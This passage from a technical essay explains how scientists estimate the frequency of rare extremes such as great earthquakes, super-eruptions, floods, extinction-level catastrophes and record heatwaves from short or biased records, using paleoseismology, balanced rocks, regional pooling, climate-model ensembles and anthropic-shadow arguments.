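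*Quasi-periodic recurrence of large earthquakes on the southern San Andreas fault* (2010) examined a trench record of 29 ruptures over 3,000 years at Wrightwood. It found that the ruptures recurred more regularly than they would in a Poisson process and did not cluster. The result held when the researchers tried other interpretations of the sediments.

Ghazoui and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Lake Rara. They counted 50 turbidites in 6,000 years and attributed all of them to earthquakes. The intervals had a coefficient of variation of 0.90 ± 0.09 and fitted a Poisson process with some clustering. For about 150 years after an earthquake, further earthquakes were more frequent than in randomly generated sequences. They also compared records worldwide and found that those with more earthquakes tended to have higher coefficients of variation. They suspect that much of the regularity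 reported in the literature comes from small samples.

That comparison mixes two kinds of record, and the longest ones they examine closely come from lakes and the seafloor, where sediments preserve evidence of earthquakes from several faults. If several faults each break fairly regularly but out of step, the combined sequence looks random. *A New Approach to Statistical Analysis of Paleoseismic Data* (Williams and Goodwin, 2017), an earlier test of 19 records, is consistent with this explanation. It found that every record with more than 13 earthquakes was more regular than expected by chance, which small samples cannot explain.

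*Periodic, random or clustered?* (2020) compiled long lake records and interpreted them using nearby faults. A coefficient of 0.3 to 0.4 can come from a single isolated fault, while a value of about 1 may mean that several faults shake the lake. Most lakes near plate boundaries had values of 0.5 to 0.7, which suggests one dominant fault and some minor ones. Earthquakes away from plate boundaries were random or clustered, and the coefficient around the Dead Sea was 1 to 1.5.

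The evidence therefore favours a renewal model for a fast-moving fault on a plate boundary, with a coefficient of variation large enough to avoid overstating how predictable the next earthquake is. A Poisson model is reasonable for the shaking at a place with several dangerous faults, which building designers there need to know. Neither model describes clustered earthquakes well. When earthquakes cluster, another is most likely soon after the last one, which is when a renewal model gives the lowest probability.

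### Cascadia

The Cascadia subduction zone lies off the Pacific coast of North America, from northern California to British Columbia. Its last great earthquake, in 1700, sent a tsunami as far as Japan. Researchers have studied its marshes, lakes and seafloor for decades, but their estimates of how often great earthquakes occur there still differ by more than a factor of two.

| Evidence | Earthquakes counted | Average interval |
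|---|---|---|
| Coastal soils and tsunami sand, 6,700 years (Nelson and colleagues) | All great ruptures in the centre and south | 370–420 years |
| The same, last 3,000 years | Only those that broke the whole centre and south | 510–540 years |
| Seafloor turbidites, 10,000 years (*Turbidite Event History*) | Great ruptures in the north | 500–530 years |
| The same | All ruptures in the south | about 240 years |

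*Turbidite Event History* (Goldfinger, 2011) attributes 41 seafloor layers in the south to earthquakes. About half are thinner and do not extend north. Under a Poisson model, an average interval of 240 years gives a 12% chance of an earthquake in 30 years, and an average interval of 500 years gives 6%.

The estimates disagree partly because they count different earthquakes. The southern part can break alone or with the north, so it should have more earthquakes than the north. Coastal marshes may also have a higher perception threshold, because a smaller rupture might shake loose seafloor sediment without lowering the land enough to submerge the marsh soil.

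The coastal count also assumes the fewest ruptures that could explain the evidence. Nelson and colleagues evaluated 554 radiocarbon ages from 14 sites, none of which recorded every earthquake, and used this assumption to match the sites. They note that radiocarbon cannot distinguish one rupture of the whole zone from several partial ruptures minutes or decades apart, so their intervals are maximum estimates. Leonard (2010) found that intervals in the marsh records lengthen northward from about 230 to 480 years, much like those in the turbidite records. But that study used the turbidites to match the marsh records, so the agreement is only partly independent.

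Some geologists doubt the turbidite count. Atwater, Carson and colleagues argued in *Rethinking turbidite paleoseismology along the Cascadia subduction zone* (2014) that along one route the supply of sediment limited the number of turbidites more than shaking did. A slope that has just collapsed may have little sediment left to release in the next earthquake.

*Algorithm raises new questions about Cascadia earthquake record* (2024) describes how Nieminski and colleagues then tested whether turbidites in different places match. They used an algorithm that stretches and compresses the magnetic profiles of two layers to find the best fit, and compared the results with 10,000 random pairs. In nine cores, most of the matches that earlier researchers had made were no better than random. The exceptions were between layers no more than about 15 miles apart. This result removes much of the evidence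 that the layers came from the same earthquake, but it does not show that they came from different ones, since turbidites vary a great deal even over short distances. The researchers say that the overall estimate of about 500 years need not change, because it also rests on other data.

In January 2026, USGS reported evidence from newer seafloor surveys, described in *Widespread abyssal turbidites record megathrust earthquake-triggered landslides and coseismic deformation* (2026), that great earthquakes repeatedly set off landslides on the deep seafloor. This again strengthens the case that earthquakes caused the turbidites there, though each match between distant cores still needs its own evidence.

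Coastal soils can also be misread. In *Minimal stratigraphic evidence for coseismic coastal subsidence*, Nelson, Hawkes and colleagues (2021) describe up to 12 boundaries between peat and mud at an estuary in central Oregon. Geologists often attribute such boundaries to great earthquakes, but the microscopic fossils and sediments ruled out any sudden subsidence of more than half a metre in 2,000 years.

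The choice of probability model adds to these differences. Milliner, Oskin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Time-Dependent Probabilities of Full-Margin Rupture Along the Cascadia Subduction Zone*, regard ruptures of the entire zone as inconsistent with a Poisson process and use a renewal model. But intervals in the coastal record range from about 50 to 850 years, and the shortest may separate a great rupture from a smaller one that followed it. Whether the sequence looks regular therefore depends on which earthquakes are included.

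### Checking the interval against the slip rate

The movement of a fault provides a check that requires no list of past earthquakes. Over many earthquakes, their total slip has to keep up with the movement of the two sides, so

average recurrence interval = average slip per earthquake / long-term slip rate.

A fault that moves 25 millimetres a year and slips 5 metres in each earthquake should break every 200 years on average. Geologists measure the long-term rate from offset landforms of known age, and satellite positioning gives the present rate.

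USGS states that the two sides of the San Andreas fault have moved at least 560 kilometres past each other in 15 to 20 million years, which is roughly 28 to 37 millimetres a year. If that rate applied at Pallett Creek today, an interval of 135 years would require an average slip of 3.8 to 5 metres per earthquake. In the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, slip varied from 0.5 to 9.7 metres along the fault. The required slip falls within that range, so the dated interval is plausible, but this is a loose test because the slip varied by a factor of nearly 20.

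The formula also assumes that all the movement happens in earthquakes of the size in question. Some faults creep, and some subduction zones release strain in slow movements that cause no shaking. If half the movement happens in these ways, the interval between earthquakes is twice what the formula gives. Smaller earthquakes and neighbouring faults also account for some of the movement.

The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends dated earthquakes as a "reality check" on hazard models in *The Contribution of Palaeoseismology to Seismic Hazard Assessment in Site Evaluation* (2015). New Zealand offers an example. Its national hazard model estimated how often the Hikurangi subduction zone breaks from plate motion, recent earthquakes, the locking of the plates and slow slip, without using the dated prehistoric ones. Cochran, Stirling and colleagues (2017), in *Paleoseismology and Seismic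 Hazard of the Hikurangi Megathrust, New Zealand*, compared the two:

| Part of the zone | Hazard model | Dated sediments |
|---|---|---|
| South | 340 years | two earthquakes about 350 years apart |
| Centre | 590 years | 810 years |
| North | 470 years | 800 years |

The close match in the south is weak confirmation of the model because it involves only one interval, although Cochran and colleagues consider it important. Under a Poisson process, a 350-year interval is compatible with an average interval anywhere from about 100 to 14,000 years.

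The disagreement in the centre is also inconclusive. The estimate of 810 years comes from nine sudden drops of the coast in 7,300 years, and the exact 95% limits for nine events put the average interval between about 430 and 1,800 years. The model's 590 years is well within that range, and there are signs that some earthquakes are missing from the sediments. The gap is larger in the north. Possible explanations are missed earthquakes, more slow slip than the model assumes, or rarer earthquakes with more slip in each.

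## Evidence that an extreme did not happen

Trenches and lake sediments show when faults broke but reveal little about how hard the ground shook at a particular place. Old, fragile objects can set an upper limit on that shaking. If a boulder, of the kind geologists call a precariously balanced rock, has stood on a narrow base for 10,000 years, no earthquake in that time shook it hard enough to knock it over. Brune (1996), in *Precariously balanced rocks and ground-motion maps for Southern California*, described more than 50 of these rocks near Victorville, only 30 kilometres from the San Andreas fault, and compared groups of them to crude shaking detectors that have been running for thousands of years.

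A standing rock is in effect a very long record with no events. If shaking above some level were certain to topple the rock, its standing for T years would imply a yearly rate of such shaking of at most about 3/T, by the rule of three. In practice, such shaking topples the rock only with some probability, and T must be counted from when the rock took on its present shape.

### How a standing rock limits past shaking

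Engineers who design dams and nuclear plants need to know the shaking with a return period of 10,000 years or more. They combine estimates of how often nearby faults break with models of how strongly each earthquake shakes the site. Experts disagree about these inputs, so engineers repeat the calculation for many combinations of them. Each combination gives a hazard curve, which shows how often on average the shaking exceeds each level. The curves can differ greatly. Those for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada gave 10,000-year peak accelerations from 0.2 to 0.9 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity.

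*Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks* (Rood, Rood and colleagues, 2020) used seven rocks to narrow this range at Double Rock, near the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in central California. The main threat there is the offshore Hosgri fault, about 6 kilometres away. The rocks stand on former sea stacks of hard chert, which are now on dry land because the ground rose and the sea level fell.

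How easily a rock topples depends mainly on its slenderness. Let α be the angle between the vertical and a line from the point on which the rock would pivot to its centre of mass. A steady sideways acceleration of g tan α is just enough to tip it. Earlier studies multiplied this by 1.3, because shaking is not a steady push, and treated the result as a sharp threshold, which was 0.23 g for the most fragile rock at Double Rock. But toppling also depends on how long a pulse lasts, since a brief jolt may only set a rock swaying. Rood and colleagues therefore used a formula derived from shake-table experiments, which gives a probability of toppling for each strength and length of pulse. The median toppling level was 0.45 g, nearly twice the old threshold, so the older method could have led them to reject correct hazard curves.

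The rocks were dated using beryllium-10, which cosmic rays produce in quartz near the surface at about four atoms per gram per year. A thick block of stone shields the rock behind it. When the block falls away, beryllium-10 starts to build up on the exposed face, and its concentration shows how long ago the block fell. The 31 samples had ages from 17,000 to 95,000 years. A balanced rock reaches its present shape when the last of its neighbours falls, so the youngest ages are the relevant ones. Six of them clustered around 21,000 years, with a 90% range of 2,400 years either way.

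The test then takes three steps:

1. For each hazard curve, multiply the yearly rate of each level of shaking by the chance that it topples the rock, and add up the results to get a yearly toppling rate r.
2. Calculate the chance that the rock survives for T years, (1 − r)^T.
3. Discard every curve that gives a chance below 5%, and recalculate the mean and range from the rest.

With T at 21,000 years, this discards any curve that would topple the rock more than about once in 7,000 years. The test had a large effect on the estimated 10,000-year shaking:

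| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.02 g | 0.74 g | −27% |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0.47–1.51 g | 0.44–0.97 g | range 49% narrower |

The conference version, Caklais, Rood and colleagues (2020), *Earthquake hazard assessment uncertainty reduced by fragile geologic features*, gave rounded figures of 30% and 50%. It also set the cut-off at a 95% chance of survival, which would be far stricter, because it would discard curves under which the rock had a 90% chance of surviving. When Rood and colleagues varied the rock's age and fragility within their uncertainties, the mean fell by between 8% and 51%.

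Even the revised mean looks high. If shaking exceeded 0.74 g once in 10,000 years on average, it would have done so about twice since the rock became fragile, yet the rock has an even chance of toppling at only 0.45 g. A graphical comparison in the paper suggested that 93% of the curves were inconsistent with the rock, assuming that the curves do not cross. Removing the highest 93% would have left almost nothing above about 0.5 g, but the remaining range extends to 0.97 g, so either the curves cross a great deal or the comparison overstated the conflict. The cut-off is also crude, because a curve that implies a 6% chance of the rock surviving keeps the same weight as one that implies a 90% chance.

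A standing rock can only lower the estimated hazard, because it conflicts only with hazard curves that predict strong shaking. Overestimating the rock's age or fragility is therefore a more serious mistake than underestimating it, because it makes a nuclear plant look safer than it is.

### Rocks beside the San Andreas fault

*Balanced boulders in earthquake country highlight interconnected faults* (Morton, 2015) describes 36 boulders still standing in the San Bernardino Mountains, within 10 kilometres of both the San Andreas and San Jacinto faults. Most had been exposed for 10,000 to 18,000 years, long enough for about 100 large earthquakes. In laboratory and field tests, Lisa Grant Ludwig and her colleagues found that, according to current models, all 36 should have fallen.

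*Validation of earthquake ground-motion models in southern California* (Rood, Rood and colleagues, 2023) tested several models of shaking against 20 rocks between about 1,000 and 50,000 years old. None was consistent with the survival of all 20. Removing the model that conflicted with the most rocks lowered the mean 2,475-year shaking by only 2% to 7% and narrowed the range by 10% to 36%.

Rood, Stafford and Rood (2024), in *San Andreas fault earthquake hazard model validation using probabilistic analysis*, found a much larger effect near the Mojave section of the fault, the closest to Los Angeles. They used five rocks at Lovejoy Buttes, 15 kilometres from the fault. Instead of a cut-off, they used Bayesian updating, which adjusts the weight of each hazard estimate according to the chance it gave of all five rocks surviving. This lowered the mean 10,000-year shaking by 65% and narrowed the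 range by 72%. The joint chance has to allow for the rocks having been through the same earthquakes, because multiplying five separate chances would count the same period without destructive shaking five times.

A change of 65% suggests that something in the original model is wrong, but the rocks cannot be used to identify the error. Trenches across the San Andreas fault leave little doubt that large earthquakes are frequent, so the error is more likely in the modelled strength of shaking at the rocks. Grant Ludwig suggests that ruptures jumping between the San Andreas and San Jacinto faults may weaken the shaking near the 36 boulders. Anna Rood, quoted in Cano Bordajandi's *'Rock recorders' reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for LA* (2024), says that the mismatch "raises important questions about our understanding of earthquake processes". Reweighting does not answer those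 questions, because if every available model makes the rocks' survival improbable, reweighting gives the most weight to the least bad model, which may still be wrong.

### Undisturbed river terraces

River terraces, which are strips of former floodplain that stand above the present river, provide similar evidence. A flood that covers a terrace deeply enough will strip away its soil or bury it under fresh sediment, so an old, undisturbed soil shows that no such flood has happened since the soil began to form. Hydrologists date the soil and use a hydraulic model to estimate the discharge that would have disturbed it. The result is a non-exceedance bound, a discharge that the river has not exceeded for a known number of years.

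In a flood-frequency calculation, the bound is a perception threshold that no flood has exceeded. A terrace undisturbed for 3,000 years can therefore raise the minimum return period for larger floods to about 1,000 years, far longer than a gauge record could show.

The bound has to allow for shallow floods that crossed the terrace without leaving a trace. It also depends on the height of the riverbed. If the river has cut downward since the soil formed, smaller floods would once have reached the terrace, so a bound calculated from today's channel is too high, which is a cautious error. If the bed has risen, the bound is too low and large floods seem rarer than they are.

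### The rocks that fell

Geologists can measure only the balanced rocks that are still standing, which creates a risk of survivor bias, the error of treating the survivors of a process as typical of everything that went through it. In a letter to *American Scientist*, John Freidenfelds asked whether the conclusions would change if the area had contained millions of balanced rocks 1,000 years ago and today's were the rare exceptions (Freidenfelds and Purvance 2007).

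How strongly a surviving rock counts against a hazard model depends on whether neighbouring rocks fall together. Suppose that the model gives each rock a 5% chance of surviving to the present and that the site once had 100 of them. If the rocks fall independently, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one would remain, so finding one would be no evidence against the model. But if any shaking above 0.5 g topples every rock of that kind, the chance of finding a survivor is still 5%, however many rocks the site once had. Real sites lie between these cases, because the rocks share the same earthquakes but differ in shape and footing.

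Matthew Purvance replied that if today's rocks were the survivors of an enormous population, places without earthquakes should have huge numbers of them. His group had surveyed similar terrain in the Mojave National Preserve, where earthquake hazard is very low. Rocks that are hard to topple were about as common there as at sites 30 kilometres from the San Andreas fault. Rocks that weak shaking would topple were numerous in the preserve but missing at the sites near the fault. These surveys were preliminary, but they suggest that few of the sturdier rocks have fallen, so survivor bias should be small for them.

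Missing fragile rocks can give a lower limit on past shaking that standing rocks can't provide. Active Tectonics' *A simple evolutionary model for fragile geologic features* compares erosion to the ripening of fruit on a tree. Rocks gradually become more fragile until an earthquake shakes down the most fragile ones. If a landscape lacks fragile rocks that similar landscapes have, strong shaking probably removed them.

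The choice of sites can also bias estimates of hazard. If geologists search 100 valleys for the most fragile old rocks or the oldest terraces, they will find them where earthquakes or floods happen to have been mildest. The limits these features place on past earthquakes or floods are still valid for those valleys, but applying them to the whole region would understate its hazard. Studying only rivers that have just flooded has the opposite effect.

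### When the survivors are the observers

A catastrophe that wiped out humanity would have left nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the past frequency of such events is therefore misleadingly low. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that no observer could find in the past.

Their basic model, which also appears in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), covers one period of time. A catastrophe happens with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among the histories in which humans are still alive, the share that contain a catastrophe is

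PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose that a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each million years and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. The chance that survivors have an eruption in their past million years is 0.05/0.55, or one in 11, so the true probability is 5.5 times what they would expect from their own past. This ratio grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in past frequencies for events that would certainly have killed everyone.

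They expect the bias to affect hazards known mainly from traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts and the largest volcanic eruptions. Astronomers can reduce it by counting asteroids directly and by observing exploding stars in other galaxies, because neither kind of evidence depends on what happened to our ancestors.

Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon with greater energy for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that, by the same argument, observers would find their planet intact however dangerous such collisions were. *A Pin and a Balloon* goes further and suggests that a catastrophe may be long overdue, so a small human action could trigger it.

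### Humanity's age as a record

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) treats human survival as a long record with no events. For each record, the table shows the yearly probabilities of natural extinction that would give a 10% and a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, assuming a constant rate.

| Record | 10% chance of lasting | One-in-a-million chance |
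|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* with older Moroccan fossils, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The true rate is therefore very unlikely to exceed 1 in 14,000 a year and is probably below 1 in 87,000. The last row gives an upper limit only for the extinction rate of the whole genus, because several human species died out during those 2 million years. A single species could face a higher rate.

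Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for an anthropic shadow by assuming that early humans needed time to become capable of studying their own past. If that ability arises by chance at a constant rate, however slow, the upper bounds on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two. If the extinction rate were high, the few populations that became observers would have done so unusually early and would see a shorter past than humans do.

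The bounds fail only if observers always take nearly the same time to emerge. If they always take 200,000 years, every observer finds at least 200,000 years of history, whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible, since some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

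They also compared the bounds with records that do not depend on human survival. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Both rates are well below 1 in 87,000 a year. By one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen as often as every 17,000 years, but most were probably too small to threaten the human species.

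### The case against the shadow

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed in the first place. Suppose that n periods contained k eruptions and that humanity survived them all. If each period has an eruption with probability p, and humanity survives each eruption with probability q, the probability of this history is

[n!/(k!(n − k)!)] p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) q^k.

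The factor q^k is the same for every value of p, so it does not affect which value fits best. The best estimate is k/n, just as it would be if the eruptions were harmless. The shadow appears only if the analyst takes survival for granted and divides by its probability, (1 − p + pq)^n. With f = k/n, the best estimate then rises to

f / [q + (1 − q)f].

If one eruption occurred in 11 periods and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, the two estimates of p are 9% and 50%, which reproduces the factor of 5.5. But humanity would have had only a 0.14% chance of surviving all 11 periods if p were 50%, compared with 39% if p were 9%, so survival alone favours the lower value by a factor of about 280. Given survival, seeing only one eruption favours the higher value by a factor of about 4. Together, the two factors favour 9% by about 70. Thomas calls ignoring the larger factor a form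 of base-rate neglect. The formula that Ćirković and colleagues give for a series of disasters splits into the same two factors, so it does not produce the bias either.

To show that being a survivor makes no difference, Thomas imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on a safe Mars. Jill could have seen a dead Earth, so nobody would object if she took Earth's survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything she knows about both planets. They differ only in who they are, which seems to have no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

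This argument is convincing for a single planet with a known history. A defender of the shadow could reply that in a universe with enough planets, some observers will exist at almost any rate of catastrophe, and all of them will live on planets that were spared. Whether that matters depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers still dispute. Thomas acknowledges the dispute but thinks ordinary reasoning about chances should not have to wait until it is settled.

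The dispute matters little for the extinction bound. On Thomas's view the bound needs no correction, even if becoming an observer takes a fixed time, because surviving that long was itself evidence of a low extinction rate. The dispute also matters little for physics disasters. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the Earth's late formation as evidence instead of its survival, since frequent disasters would make observers more likely to be on planets that formed early. They found an average interval of at least 2.5 billion years between disasters, and Thomas's direct method gives 4.5 billion. The dispute matters much more for the rate of catastrophes that humanity would rarely survive, where the estimates are 9% and 50%. For those catastrophes, evidence from telescopes or the fossils of other species is better than either calculation.

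The extinction bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, but it can still help to judge a natural danger that modern life has made worse. For a natural disease to now have a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14 under the weakest of these bounds, or 870 under the strictest. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival provide no bound on the risk from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or artificial general intelligence, because earlier humans never faced them.

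## Pooling many places and simulating many years

Old boulders and river terraces extend the record at one place. Data from other places or from computer simulations can also extend a short record, provided the other places are similar to the one being studied, or the simulated weather is similar to the weather there.

### Regional frequency analysis

Gauges in one region often catch the same kinds of storm but different amounts of rain, for instance because one stands on a hillside and another on a plain. Regional frequency analysis, which Hosking and Wallis set out in 1993, removes that difference before combining the records. Risser (2024), in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*, describes the idea as trading space for time. It takes four steps:

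1. Find the typical extreme at each site, usually the average of its yearly maxima.
2. Divide each of the site's yearly maxima by that average.
3. Fit one curve, such as a GEV distribution, to the ratios from all the sites.
4. Multiply the curve by a site's own average to get its return levels.

Suppose the shared curve puts the 100-year event at 2.2 times the average yearly maximum. A gauge on the plain with an average of 40 millimetres then has a 100-year level of 88 millimetres, and one on the hillside with an average of 70 millimetres has a level of 154 millimetres. Each site's own record is needed only to estimate its average, and a few decades of data are enough to do that fairly well. The shape parameter is very hard to estimate from a single short record, so it is estimated from all the sites together.

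The method fails if the sites do not share a curve. The usual test takes a measure of relative spread at each site and calculates how much it varies between sites. Call this variation V. The analyst then simulates several hundred artificial regions with records of the same lengths, in which every site does share one curve. If V has a mean of m and a standard deviation of s in those regions, the test statistic is

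H = (V − m)/s.

Analysts usually accept a region if H is below 1, and split it or drop some sites if H is above 2. But passing the test is weak evidence about the far tail. If a valley is exposed to a rare kind of storm that misses its neighbours, its record could show the same spread as theirs until such a storm occurs.

### How correlation shrinks a pooled record

Neighbouring gauges often record the same storm, so their years are not separate evidence. If any two of N sites have a correlation of ρ between their yearly maxima, the average over all of them is only as precise as the average over

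N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent sites. The table applies this to 20 sites with 50 years each. The last column uses the formula that Koutsoyiannis gives for the standard error of the shape parameter, treating the equivalent years as ordinary ones.

| Correlation between sites | Equivalent independent years | Standard error of the shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 149 | 0.06 |
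| 0.6 | 81 | 0.08 |

A single site with 50 years of data has a standard error of 0.11, so pooling helps even when the sites are strongly correlated. But adding more sites soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of such sites would provide no more information than 167 independent years. Correlation does not bias the estimate, but an analyst who ignores it will report an uncertainty range that is far too narrow. The same problem arises when many deployments of one AI model share its faults.

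The formula is exact only for averages, and extremes can behave differently. Readings from two gauges may agree closely in ordinary years even if their worst storms come in different years. The pooled record then contains more information about the tail than the table suggests.

### Large volcanic eruptions

No single volcano has had enough great eruptions to estimate a rate from, so volcanologists pool eruptions from around the world. The volcanoes do not need to be alike, because volcanologists want the global rate rather than the rate at each one. If each volcano's eruptions follow a Poisson process, the pooled eruptions do too, and their rate is the sum of the separate rates.

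Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, started from a database of nearly 1,400 eruptions in the past 100,000 years. They measured size by

M = log₁₀(erupted mass in kilograms) − 7,

so each whole step means ten times as much material. An eruption of magnitude 8, often called a super-eruption, throws out a trillion tonnes.

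The number of eruptions in the database falls quickly with age, because erosion and burial hide old deposits and fewer people were there to describe eruptions. If eruptions happened at a constant rate and all left a record, their running total would rise in a straight line. Rougier and colleagues plotted the total for each band of magnitude and found that it rose increasingly steeply towards the present. For each band below magnitude 7.5, they judged by eye when recording became practically complete and discarded older eruptions. Most of the remaining eruptions came from the last 2,000 years. They used the full 100,000 years only for magnitude 7.5 and above.

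The same reasoning applies to perception thresholds for floods. Discarding so much data widens the range of the estimate, but keeping it would have made eruptions look rarer than they are. The cut-off dates are also imperfect. *Regional and global under-recording of large explosive eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and Cashman, 2018) found that the chance that an eruption was recorded varies by region and period, even within the last 1,000 years.

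Rounding caused a second bias. Recorded magnitudes pile up on whole numbers, probably because volcanologists round to the nearest one. Sheldrake and Caricchi had grouped eruptions into bands such as 5 to 6, which gained eruptions of magnitude 4.8 or 4.9 that someone had rounded up. Rougier and colleagues used bands centred on whole numbers, such as 4.5 to 5.5. Their return periods differ from earlier ones in both directions:

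| Magnitude | Earlier estimates | Rougier and colleagues | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6–10 years | 14 years | 11–17 |
| 6 | 35–200 years | 110 years | 80–170 |
| 7 | 370–2,000 years | 1,200 years | 680–2,100 |
| 8 | 45,000–714,000 years | 17,000 years | 5,200–48,000 |

Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer based the earlier estimate for magnitude 8 on 42 eruptions from the past 36 million years. Rougier and colleagues object that many eruptions that old must be missing from the record, and that the rate has probably changed over so long a period.

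Rougier and colleagues' own estimate also depends heavily on eruptions that nobody has found. A return period of 17,000 years implies about six super-eruptions in the past 100,000 years. For that period the database holds only four eruptions between magnitude 7.5 and 8.5, plus the larger eruption of Toba in Indonesia 73,000 years ago. They fitted a smooth curve to eruptions of all sizes, and it passes well above the count of four. They conclude that about eight eruptions in this band have yet to be identified, or fewer if the database lists some at too low a magnitude.

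It also assumes that the rates of smaller eruptions can be used to estimate the rates of the largest. *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions* (2010) corrected for missing eruptions over roughly the past 10,000 years and got reliable results up to magnitude 7. Extending the fitted curve further gave an upper limit well below the size of the largest known eruptions, which the paper attributes to a different mechanism above magnitude 7. Rougier and colleagues can think of no physical reason for a break in the curve, and fixed their upper limit at 9.3, just above the largest known eruption. If their estimate is right, geologists will find several more deposits of this size, so fieldwork could help settle the matter.

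### Simulating winters that never happened

In January 2014 south-east England had 30% more rain than in any other January for over a century, and the Thames valley flooded. Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues (2017) asked in *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate* whether anyone could have anticipated it. Their method, UNSEEN (Unprecedented Simulated Extremes using Ensembles), uses a climate model to simulate extra years.

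The Met Office, Britain's weather service, had run its model forward from the observed state of the air, sea and ice every May and November since 1980. It made 40 runs from each starting date. Weather is chaotic, so the runs soon diverged, and each produced a different winter that could have happened in the climate of that year. Together they supplied 22,400 months between October and March, compared with 210 observed ones.

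The simulated months are worth using only if they resemble real ones. Thompson and colleagues compared four properties of monthly rainfall:

- the mean;
- the standard deviation;
- the skewness;
- the kurtosis, or how much weight lies in the tails.

They cut the simulations into thousands of artificial records, each as long as the real one, and calculated the four properties for each. A region passed if every observed value lay within the middle 95% of the simulated values. South-east England, the Midlands, East Anglia and north-east England all passed.

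This check can detect a model whose ordinary months are too wet or too dry, but 35 years of data are too few to test whether it gets a once-in-300-years month right. At Athens, as described earlier, a distribution with the wrong tail usually passed a test on 34 years of rainfall. Thompson and colleagues warn that results from a single model may be overconfident.

In the simulations, south-east England had a 7% chance of breaking at least one monthly rainfall record in a given winter. The chance of a broken record in at least one of the four regions was 34%. According to the Met Office's *High risk of unprecedented rainfall*, the British government used the research in its National Flood Resilience Review.

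Short records are easy to break, so these percentages are less alarming than they sound. In a stationary climate, the next January has a 1-in-36 chance of being wetter than the previous 35. Across six winter months the chance of at least one record is about 16%, and across four independent regions it is about 49%. The simulated chances are lower, partly because rain in one region often falls in the others too.

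In the simulations, December broke its observed rainfall record most often, which suggests that the region has been lucky not to have had a wetter December. January 2014's rainfall of 205 millimetres had a yearly chance of just over 1%. Samples of only 35 simulated years were consistent with a 1% yearly chance of at least 234 millimetres, whereas the full set put that chance at 0.05%. Ludwig and colleagues used the same approach to estimate the return period of the 2021 Ahr storm from 12,500 simulated years.

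### The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave

In late June 2021, a mass of high pressure stalled over the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada. Sinking air warmed as it compressed, clear skies let in the sun, and moist Pacific air had already brought extra heat. Portland reached 46.7°C, five degrees above its previous record. The village of Lytton in British Columbia set a Canadian record of 49.6°C, and wildfires spread there the next day. The heat killed an estimated 619 people in British Columbia, 196 in Washington and 100 in Oregon.

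In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heatwave on the Pacific Coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues averaged the daily maximum temperature over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. The average reached 39.7°C in 2021, and the previous record since 1950 was 34.0°C. They fitted a GEV distribution whose location rises with global temperature, and treated the 2021 value in three ways.

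When Philip and colleagues left out 2021, the curve matched the earlier years very well. Its shape parameter was about −0.4, which set an upper bound of 35.5°C, so the heatwave was impossible under that curve. Next, still without 2021, they rejected any curve with an upper bound below 39.7°C. This fitted the earlier years noticeably worse and gave a return period of at least 10,000 years. Including 2021 gave a return period of about 1,000 years, with a lower limit of 100. They chose this last estimate, although they found none of the three approaches fully satisfying.

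Bercos-Hickey, O'Brien and Wehner (2022), in *Anthropogenic Contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave*, fitted a separate curve to each American station and found that much of the heatwave exceeded the curves' upper bounds. Including the 2021 values raised the bounds, but the new curves failed a test of fit at many stations. They concluded that the 2021 temperatures came from a different distribution than earlier yearly maxima, and that the 1,000-year estimate deserves little confidence.

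We can test that conclusion in a climate model, where extremes come from a known process. In *How Unexpected Was the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave?*, McKinnon and Simpson (2022) examined 351 places in a model where a comparable heatwave had occurred during 8,550 simulated years. For each place, they fitted a GEV distribution to 71 years that did not include the heatwave. All but one of the fits passed a standard test, yet 64% of them gave the heatwave a probability of zero. An upper bound estimated from 71 years of data can therefore easily be too low, and exceeding it is poor evidence that something new has happened.

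Short records also generally lead to estimates of high return levels that are too low and return periods of rare heatwaves that are too long (Zeder, 2023, *The Effect of a Short Observational Record*). Zeder, Sippel and Fischer (2023) attribute this to fitted shape parameters that tend to be too low, which Bayesian methods partly correct.

### Sharing information between stations

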